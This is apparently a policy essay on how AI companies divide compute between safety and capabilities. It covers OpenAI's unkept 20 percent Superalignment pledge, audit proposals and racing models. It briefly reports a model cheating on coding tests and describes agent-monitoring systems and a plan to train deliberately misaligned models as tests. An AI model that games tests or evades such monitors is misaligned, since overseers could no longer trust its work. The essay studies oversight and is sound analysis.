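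Some of the 4 percent may not be safety research, because Dean and Larsen define the category as research that does little for capabilities. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) uses a related definition, under which some narrow product development counts as non-capabilities work. The 64 percent includes research that helps both safety and capabilities. If a tenth of that 64 percent were alignment research that also improved the product, safety research could be as much as 15 percent of research compute.

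These categories suit a compute cap, but measuring how much alignment research a company does would require a separate figure for work that does both.

Safety's share of compute can also fall while the amount of compute used for safety grows. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a company whose safety share fell from 6 to 4 percent over that time would still end up with a third more compute for safety. The amount matters more if alignment needs a certain quantity of research, and the share matters more if alignment has to keep pace with capabilities.

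Anthropic cautioned that its 6 percent figure does not measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training the most advanced models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). This caution is reasonable for a team of people who mostly read, write and run small experiments. It applies less as AI systems take over the work, because their labor also uses compute.

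### Work that is hard to classify

Teaching a model to follow instructions is probably the most important overlap. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a small model trained with human feedback to those from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The training made the model do what its users intended, which is the aim of alignment research, and it also made the product much better. Because the training did both, none of that work would count toward safety under Dean and Larsen's rule.

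Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can begin as safety work and later improve capabilities. For example, an experiment to find out why a model cheats on coding tests looks like pure safety research at first, so the company reports it as safety. If engineers use the result a month later to fix the training data, the experiment has also helped to make a more capable model.

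Monitoring a company's own AI agents is clearly safety work. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 a system that checks what Anthropic's agents are about to do examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers. But the need for monitoring grows with the number of agents. Suppose agents doing capabilities research use 30 percent of a company's compute, and monitoring them adds 20 percent to that, in line with the overhead OpenAI has given for its own monitoring. Monitoring would then take 6 percent of the company's compute, more than all the non-capabilities research in Dean and Larsen's example. The safety share would more than double without any additional alignment research.

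Cybersecurity protects the public if it stops criminals or hostile states from stealing a dangerous model. It also protects the company's trade secrets, so the company would pay for much of it anyway. Security takes many people and few chips, so counting it as safety work could change the safety share of staff or money a lot but the share of compute very little. Westover and Sheffield don't worry much about how their definition treats activities that use little compute.

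A large set of computer-scored hacking tasks can test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but it is equally useful for training the next model to hack better. Dean and Larsen's sample log has an entry for a script called "evals.py" and a dataset called "rl-envs-v2". The script's name suggests a test, but "rl" suggests reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, so an auditor would have to find out what the job was for.

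In such cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little. They want a definition that would still work if companies adjusted or relabeled their projects to avoid it. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be the most robust choice, but they reject it, partly because companies should be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), which is about how regulators should count the resources behind a model, would exclude work done only to reduce risks to society. Training a model to follow instructions would still count, and testing its hacking ability would be excluded only if the company never trained on the test's tasks.

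Strict definitions like these make the safety share look smaller than it is. They also reward a company for choosing safety research that customers wouldn't pay for, so the bias may do some good.

The overlap also affects how early a regulator can set a fixed safety share. In Gan's model, the regulator loses little by committing to a share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities.

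### Safetywashing

Richard Ren and colleagues studied a similar confusion in *Safetywashing* (2024). The title refers to presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety, and they investigated how easily safety benchmarks, the standard tests for measuring safety, allow this.

"Safetywashing" collected many language models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning and used the main pattern in the scores to give each model a single number for general capability. It then compared that number with the same models' scores on safety benchmarks. If the two rise together, a company can improve its safety score just by training a more capable model. The correlation was high for many of the benchmarks, including well-known tests of truthfulness and moral judgment. It was negative for a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, because more capable models knew more of it and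 were therefore rated less safe.

The study is from 2024, and both the models and the tests have changed a lot since. A high correlation doesn't make a property unimportant, because people need truthful models however they get them. But it suggests that the property would have improved without special effort, so a company shouldn't credit the improvement to its safety research.

An auditor could use the same idea to check a project that a company has labeled as safety. If a training method raises a model's honesty score only as much as the model's gain in general ability would predict, the method is probably capabilities research. If the model becomes more honest than other models of equal ability, the safety label is better justified. This check would work for training methods that researchers can score, but not for conceptual research or much of interpretability.

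### What outsiders can count

Outsiders have tried to estimate companies' priorities from what they publish. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counted a short blog post the same as a year-long project. Finke suspects that Anthropic's safety share may have fallen only because the people who build products such as its coding tool, Claude Code, now publish more.

The comparison between companies is even weaker because the uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly overlap. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also pointed out that Google DeepMind's total includes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which makes its safety share look smaller.

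Secrecy about capabilities research can distort the count even more. Suppose a company has 40 safety projects and 400 capabilities projects of equal size, and it publishes 30 of the safety projects and 20 of the capabilities projects. Safety then makes up 60 percent of its publications but about 9 percent of its research.

Headcounts avoid this problem because a company can't keep most of its staff secret. That makes Olson's rough estimate of a few hundred safety staff at the leading companies useful. But a headcount depends on job titles, and a researcher with a thousand AI agents counts the same as one with none. According to IT之家, Claude was leading about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

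Anthropic's method for that estimate could also help measure the safety share of AI labor. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how much of each kind of task AI was doing, and a separate copy of Claude graded the result. If someone also labeled each category as safety, capabilities or both, the company could estimate how much of its AI-led work was for safety. An outsider would want to check the labels, since Anthropic's own model did both the investigating and the grading.

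Finke recommends the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index as a much better version of his count. The Summer 2026 edition is better informed, but it measures something different. OpenAI's first place for risk assessment, for example, doesn't show how the company divides its compute. A company could rise in the rankings by publishing a better policy while its safety share fell.

Anthropic's 6 percent is the most direct of the public figures, but the company chose both the definition and the week. The choice of week can change the result a lot. Suppose a company always uses 4,000 chips for safety, while capabilities research uses 36,000 in a quiet week and 96,000 during a large training run. Safety's share of research compute is 10 percent in the quiet week and 4 percent during the run. A company can also reassign chips quickly. In a passage that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute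 as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, customers and other uses.

### How verified disclosures would work

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Dean and Larsen divide the process into logging, classification, disclosure and an independent audit.

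The company would start by logging every job on its chips. For a research job, the entry would include the owner, the type of chip, the time used, and the code and data. It would also identify the AI agent that started the job and any jobs or agents the job started, so an auditor could trace a chain of automated experiments back to its origin. For customer requests, the company would record the account, the model, and whether the company later trained on the results. It would keep transcripts unless the customer had a zero data retention agreement.

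To cheat at this stage, a company could keep work out of the log, for example by running it on outside chips, or disguise its own research as a customer's. Lifland warns that auditors would have to make sure that models sold to the public weren't doing AI research that someone then brought back into the company, and that the company wasn't using a rival's models for the same purpose. Research done through an account with zero data retention would be hard to detect, because auditors would have no transcript to read.

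Auditors could compare the total compute a developer logs with an outside estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research group estimates the compute that five of the largest developers use, including on chips they rent. But an estimate that was off by 10 percent couldn't reveal that a company was hiding 5 percent of its compute.

Next, the company would classify the jobs as capabilities or non-capabilities work, using both AI and people, and estimate how much compute was idle. It would also have to convert different chips into a common unit, which would give it another way to cheat. Suppose half of a company's chips are new ones that do three times as much work as the old ones. If capabilities teams get all the new chips and safety teams get all the old ones, safety has half of the chips but only a quarter of the computing power. A company could also report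 some of its research chips as idle. In Dean and Larsen's example, idle compute is nearly twice the compute used for non-capabilities research.

Mislabeled research is harder to deal with because, as Dean and Larsen warn, it can happen without explicit deception. Once a safety label makes it easier to get chips, teams have a reason to describe borderline projects as safety work, and managers have little reason to object.

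The company would then publish its figures, perhaps every two weeks, so it couldn't choose a flattering week. Each report would include the method, the likely error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category actually went to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If the share were 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent for one report and 97 percent over six reports with fresh samples. Readers would still have to recognize any mislabeled project from the company's own description.

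Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. They want to move it as soon as possible to a channel with real penalties for false statements, such as financial reports. They expect the move would make chief executives and boards check the numbers carefully, though executives could still lie, and employees could still hide work from them.

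Finally, an outside auditor would check the report. Lifland says the auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see is doing what the company claims and that the company isn't using other compute that it can't see. Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent.

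If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error would be tolerable for a compute cap. A company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research might really be using 21 percent, still far below the 66 percent in the example without a cap. But the error would be larger than the 4 percent that the example company uses for all its non-capabilities research.

The error's effect on the safety share depends on where it occurs. If the company secretly used extra chips equal to 6 percent of its reported total for capabilities research, its safety share of research compute would be 5.4 percent instead of 5.9 percent. If half of its non-capabilities research were mislabeled, the share would be 2.9 percent. An auditor who mainly cared about the safety share should therefore spend more time checking labels than searching for hidden chips. The non-capabilities category is small, so a thorough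 check of its largest projects might be practical.

Better hardware would help less with labeling research as safety or capabilities. Gan cites research suggesting that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but notes that it is harder to tell safety research from capabilities research. Governments may still need technical tools to check each other's data centers, though an auditor whom a company allows to read its code and logs needs them less. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that rival states could quickly add to existing data centers. David (in Somerville) wrote in a December 1 review, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), that such tools weren't ready to deploy.

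### What evaluators inside a company could check

Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor how the company divides its compute, verify safety practices, and report incidents.

Evaluators with that access could read the plans behind a project, ask the researchers why they ran it, and return months later to see whether a capabilities team had used the results. That would help them classify the interpretability experiment that starts as safety research and ends up improving a model. They could also compare how long each team waits for chips and which models its agents run on, which a compute share doesn't measure. A safety team might get 6 percent of the chips but have to wait until other teams had finished with them, or have to use an older model while capabilities teams used the newest one.

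An auditor with access to a company's information may not be able to publish everything it finds. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR agreed that the company could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That concern is reasonable for training methods, and perhaps for detailed project descriptions, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the safety share. A rival could learn little about building a better model from a single percentage, and Anthropic has already published one for July. An agreement with evaluators could guarantee in advance their right to publish the share, their definition of safety work and their estimate of the error.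 It could also bar the company from canceling the check partway through, as Anthropic did during METR's stay.

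## OpenAI's 20% compute pledge and what companies promise now

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for alignment on July 5, 2023, when no outside evaluator had this kind of access. It announced a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the two wrote that the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to alignment over the next four years.

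They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up the work and align more capable systems step by step. To check whether they could trust the first such system, they would automate the search for bad behavior and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. The pledge was an early attempt to reserve chips for the plan that companies describe today. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023).

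Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated the episode for the New Yorker in 2026, and Mowshowitz quotes their findings in *OpenAI #16*. They report that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told them the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI thus benefited right away, because worried researchers stayed, while most of the cost would come later.

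### What the team received

About six unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team's allocation never came close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. According to these people, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

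The team still published some research, including experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, the problem that Wen and colleagues later gave to their Claude agents. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never went back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

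In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left, and reassigned them. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. This may have brought them closer to the people training the models, but it left no team that could ask for the promised compute.

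Many of OpenAI's safety researchers left anyway. Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of future, more powerful systems, and only about 16 remained by August. He added that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work, so at least part of the research continued.

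Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz of The New Yorker that it received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute, short of the 20 percent pledge. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

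The two investigations probably don't provide ten independent accounts, because the team was small and some of the same people may have talked to both publications. Some may also have been angry at OpenAI. But they took a risk by talking, because OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares for criticizing it. (Altman said he had been unaware of this provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it.) Leike also complained publicly about compute. The evidence that the team was short of chips is strong, though the exact share of compute it received is less certain.

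### OpenAI's account of the promise

In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether and how it would honor the pledge. If it would not, they asked what percentage of its computing resources it did dedicate to safety research, according to the letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years. He wrote that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team, and that OpenAI was still upholding it. Altman also described it as a commitment to safety "across the entire company" in a post that NDTV reproduced.

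OpenAI has a point that the compute wasn't promised only to Leike and Sutskever's team. In 2023 the two wrote that it was for solving superintelligence alignment and that "we expect many teams to contribute". But they described the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and work on risks such as misuse and disinformation, as separate and already under way. Kwon and Altman turned the promise into one about safety in general. This is a bigger change than sharing the compute with other teams, because a lot of ordinary product safety now counts.

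OpenAI's account also doesn't fit well with Murati's reported reply. If other teams had been using the promised compute for alignment, she could have told Leike so. Instead, she reportedly told him that the commitment was unrealistic.

Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date", so a reader could think the pledge meant a fifth of all the compute OpenAI had. People had read the pledge that way from the beginning. In 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that the effort would use a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

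### How much compute 20 percent was

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

As an invented example, suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and its fleet then tripled every year. The table shows the share of the fleet that safety would receive under four readings of the pledge, based on the fleet's size at the start of each year. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

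| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of the whole fleet every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800,000 |
| 20% of the 2023 stock every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80,000 |
| 5% of the 2023 stock every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 1% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20,000 |

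The largest reading is forty times the smallest. OpenAI's 2023 wording rules out the first row, because the company promised a share of the compute it had already secured. All the other rows are possible. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for a typical developer, the 0.2 percent in the third row would fall to less than 0.1 percent.

Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a common AI chip, at the end of 2025. If that stock had tripled every year since July 2023, it would have started at about 110,000 H100s. A fifth of that is 22,000, so even a company that gave safety the full 20 percent of its 2023 stock every year would have been spending only 1.3 percent of its compute on safety by the end of 2025.

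This also makes it harder to compare the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent with the 20 percent OpenAI promised. The New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's compute at the time, while the pledge was a share of its 2023 stock. If the fleet tripled yearly, its average size over the team's ten months would have been about 1.6 times the 2023 stock. The team would then have received compute at a rate of roughly 1.6 to 3.3 percent of the 2023 stock a year, which is between a third and two-thirds of what it was due under the 5 percent reading, before any allowance for old chips.

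Under the last reading in the table, OpenAI hadn't broken its promise when it dissolved the team, because it could still deliver nearly all the compute in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. But a team that needs chips for experiments can't do much with chips that arrive three years later. Under Gan's model, it is also better to spend early.

OpenAI could now meet the broader promise that Kwon and Altman described while giving alignment research very little compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its own models in August 2026 and estimated that this uses "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than training it. The figure is unrelated to the 20 percent in the pledge, and OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute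 it monitors. But monitoring is a safety effort, so the compute it uses counts toward the pledge as OpenAI now describes it.

In the invented example, the 5 percent reading requires 0.2 percent of the fleet in the fourth year. OpenAI could meet that by monitoring the inference run on 1 percent of the fleet. Even if it had spent nothing on safety for three years and owed all 20,000 chip-years in the fourth, monitoring the inference run on less than 4 percent of the fleet would be enough. OpenAI may well be right that it is keeping its promise, but outsiders can learn very little from that about how much alignment research it does.

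### Why nobody could hold OpenAI to it

A compute pledge is easier to enforce if outsiders know what the percentage applies to, when the chips are due, who gets them, who checks, and what happens if the company falls short, but OpenAI settled almost none of these terms for its 20% pledge.

| Feature | OpenAI's pledge in 2023 | A version that outsiders could enforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Compute "secured to date", with no amount given | A share of all compute used in each period, adjusted for the quality of the chips |
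| Schedule | Any time within four years | A minimum for every quarter |
| Recipient | One new team and "many teams" besides | Named teams, or a published definition of the work that counts |
| Auditor | None | An outside auditor who can read the company's logs |
| Penalty | None | A cost that follows automatically from a shortfall |

The loose schedule may have done the most damage. Executives who refused a request for chips were only postponing part of a four-year commitment, and they could do so again the next quarter. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, long before anyone could prove that the company had missed a deadline.

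Logs like those Dean and Larsen propose could make an audit possible, but a penalty is harder to design. Bad publicity was the main penalty available in this case, and Kahn's article appeared only after OpenAI had disbanded the team. The agreements that discouraged former employees from criticizing the company weakened even that penalty. A company that wanted to bind itself could agree to give outside alignment researchers any promised chip time that its own safety teams didn't receive. Refusing a safety team's request would then free no chips for the rest of the company.

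The team might not have found good uses for a fifth of OpenAI's chips in 2023, which is a reasonable argument against such a rigid promise. A fifth of a 100,000-chip fleet is 20,000 chips, or 800 for each member of a 25-person team. This objection could be part of what Murati meant if she called the commitment unrealistic. But the team evidently wanted more compute than it got, and the objection is weaker once AI systems can do the research, because they need chips to run and can carry out many experiments at once.

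A newer proposal ties the schedule to AI capabilities. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) calls for companies to promise a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The share would rise as models improved further. ptd gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 169. The 25 percent figure is based on nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of construction costs. This loose analogy gives little reason to think 25 percent would be enough for alignment.

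A trigger like this improves on OpenAI's four years because it would come sooner if progress sped up. But 205 may be too late. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI outperforms top human experts at about 210. By an older rule of thumb that ptd uses, five points correspond to one doubling in the length of the tasks that AI can complete, so the full 25 percent might not be due until one doubling before that point. ptd admits that the demand seems like "a bad joke" next to proposals to cap research compute below 20 percent, but thinks companies might accept it and that it would set a useful precedent.

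### What companies say about allocation now

In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was working to scale safety and alignment measures "alongside capabilities". It didn't say what share of its compute they would get. A company could honestly say it was scaling safety alongside capabilities if it kept safety at 1 percent of its compute as the total grew. OpenAI also warned that it couldn't assume progress in safety would keep pace with capabilities, and it promised to slow or stop work on systems it could not adequately safeguard.

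OpenAI has reported one actual shift of compute. It said that between July 20 and August 6, 2026, most of the chips its tracked reinforcement-learning work used for Astra-class models went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. OpenAI can evidently redirect chips quickly when it decides to. But the shift lasted less than three weeks, covered only one class of models, and happened while restrictions were already holding back ordinary training. Testing security improvements is also different from learning how to align a more capable system.

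Altman had been vaguer earlier in the year, telling the New Yorker that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. When the New Yorker asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, a company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may not have known the term, but the answer is odd from a company that had promised a fifth of its 2023 compute to preventing human extinction.

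In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had closed another group with "alignment" in its name, moved its seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI had created Mission Alignment in 2024 to promote its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. According to a TechCrunch report that Ftrain quotes, the team's job was to communicate that mission to the public and to employees. Its closure is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's priorities and no evidence that technical alignment research lost chips.

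Anthropic estimated that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026, but it published this figure as a measurement rather than a promise. It wrote that it would expect its figures to shift if companies coordinated on pacing. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic also discussed how a company could use such measurements, for example to reserve resources for safety or to limit the share available to AI research agents. Wheatley describes the purpose as seeing where developers focus their efforts and how this changes over time. One week of data can't show a change, so the measurement will be more useful if Anthropic repeats it with the same definition.

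Anthropic's promises about risk mostly concern procedures. Its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, lists regular tests for dangerous capabilities, work with outside evaluators, channels for employees to report concerns, and a public risk report every three to six months that outside parties can review. A company could do all this while devoting either a large or a small share of its resources to safety. Anthropic is more specific about some of its other programs, including an initial $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits. It has also become less willing to bind itself on safety. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

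Google DeepMind also plans to use AI for alignment research, but Cotra complained in October 2025 that neither it nor its rivals had said how much AI labor they would redirect. The Future of Life Institute's rankings are only a rough guide to Meta and xAI. The institute gave xAI, but not Meta, a failing grade in the summer of 2026, and neither result can be converted into a share of compute.

Of these companies, Anthropic is probably in the best position to make a promise that outsiders could check. It already measures safety's share of its research compute, and it plans to let resident evaluators monitor the figure. It could promise to keep the share at 6 percent or more in every quarter and let the evaluators publish the result. It would also have to keep its definition of safety work constant and accept some penalty for missing the target. Even then, a minimum of 6 percent would only prevent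 a decline, so Anthropic would have to promise more than its current share to shift AI labor toward alignment.

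## What models of technology races predict about safety spending

A company that promised safety a larger share of its compute would have to consider how its rivals would respond. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem with mathematical models in which each competitor makes its best choice given what the others do. Nobody has measured the quantities needed to forecast a particular company's safety spending, but the models help explain which conditions make racers spend more or less on safety.

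### How much safety a leader can afford

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, whatever levels the losers chose. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster.

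Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity, which is how much it minds losing to that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, as long as the victory is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's safety *s*, its lead in capability *L* and the teams' enmity *e*. If the laggard lets the leader win, its expected value is *s* × (1 − *e*). To overtake the leader, it has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *L*, which is then its chance of a safe victory. So it stays behind as long as

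*s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *L*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *L* / *e*.

The leader chooses as much safety as it can have without losing first place, which is *L* / *e*, or 1 if *L* / *e* is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.1 and full enmity, its safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. If enmity falls to 0.2, its safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. At an enmity of 0.1 or less, its safety is 1 and the chance of disaster is zero.

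Suppose complete safety would take ten months of extra work. A lead of 0.1 is then one month, about what Cotra expects among the top companies. At full enmity, the leader spends its one-month lead on safety. At an enmity of 0.2, it spends five months, although its rival could win by spending slightly less than four. The rival chooses not to, because a 40 percent chance of its own safe victory is worth no more to it than a 50 percent chance of the leader's.

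A leader can therefore spend several times its lead on safety if its rival fears a disaster much more than losing. Estimates of how quickly shifting compute to safety would use up a lead usually leave this out, because they assume the rival will continue at full speed whatever the risk.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also ask how the danger changes with the number of teams and with what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team gains by skipping precautions. Their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

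| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, full enmity, maximum capability 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity, maximum capability 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, full enmity, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. When every team knows the others' capabilities, this happens because the gap between first and second place tends to shrink as teams are added. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less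 likely to come first among five.

Armstrong and colleagues call the effect of information their surprising result. The race is safest when teams don't know their own capabilities, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' can make the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. But if enmity is fairly low and skill matters little, a race can be safer when everyone knows everyone's capability than when each team knows only its own, as the last row of the table illustrates. The paper's short summary, that more information means more danger, is therefore too strong.

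Adding luck to the model further weakens the argument against sharing information. In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the team with the lower score win sometimes. It defines the "decisiveness" of a race as how much a small lead improves a team's chance of winning. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a team gains more by cutting corners on safety.

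In their main example, information about rivals increases the danger only if decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a team that is ahead by 0.1 after subtracting safety has about a 65 percent chance of winning. In less decisive races, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less hard, and this reduces the danger more than rivals who learn that they are close increase it. These models therefore give companies little reason to keep their capabilities secret for the sake of safety, unless a very small lead would decide the AI race.

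### Laggards that gamble

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a smaller lead always makes the leader less safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), complicates this. In its model, two states repeatedly decide whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or, once it has learned more, a weaker version that it understands better. A state that waits long enough can use the technology without danger, but its rival may win first.

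According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind will wait if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it isn't very capable. Catching up then makes the race more dangerous, because the state now has something worth using. But if hostility is high and the state has a decent chance of winning with what it has, it gambles. In that case catching up makes the race safer, because the state can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

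Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found something similar among people. They paired up 338 participants, who chose in each round between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent did. Falling behind also tended to make them choose it more often, and being ahead less often.

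These findings were exploratory. The researchers had predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no difference. They had also expected people's general attitudes to risk to predict their choices, but they did not. Volunteers in a short game are a poor substitute for an AI company's board, and the risks they took fell only on themselves. Still, the experiment gives some reason to worry that a company that has fallen behind will cut its safety work first.

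A leader might be able to persuade a dangerous laggard to leave the race. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the leader shares other technical discoveries with a rival that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. When being first is very valuable, this works only for some sizes of the gap between them. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a leading company offering a competitor access to its models if the competitor gave up its own attempt at superintelligence. Such a deal is hard to imagine between companies a month apart.

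### Cheaper compute and the safety tax

A safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how it interacts with the price of compute. Their developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance, and a developer with better performance is more likely to win. The odds of a safe outcome are proportional to

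(safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ),

while performance is proportional to (performance compute)^β. The safety tax is high when θ is high, which means that safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance improves.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer buys four times as much compute but keeps the same share for safety. Its performance doubles. If θ is 0.5, the odds of a safe outcome rise by 41 percent. If θ is 1.5, they fall by 29 percent, and the developer would need eight times its original safety compute, rather than four, to keep them the same. So even a developer that never reduces its safety share can become less safe as its compute grows.

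The same condition determines the effect of compute prices. When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β and safer if θ is less than α/β. AI companies' fleets are growing quickly, so it matters a great deal whether θ for alignment is above or below α/β. Jensen and colleagues note that results on some AI safety tests improve with more compute, but those results are weak evidence of how θ would behave for systems much more capable than today's.

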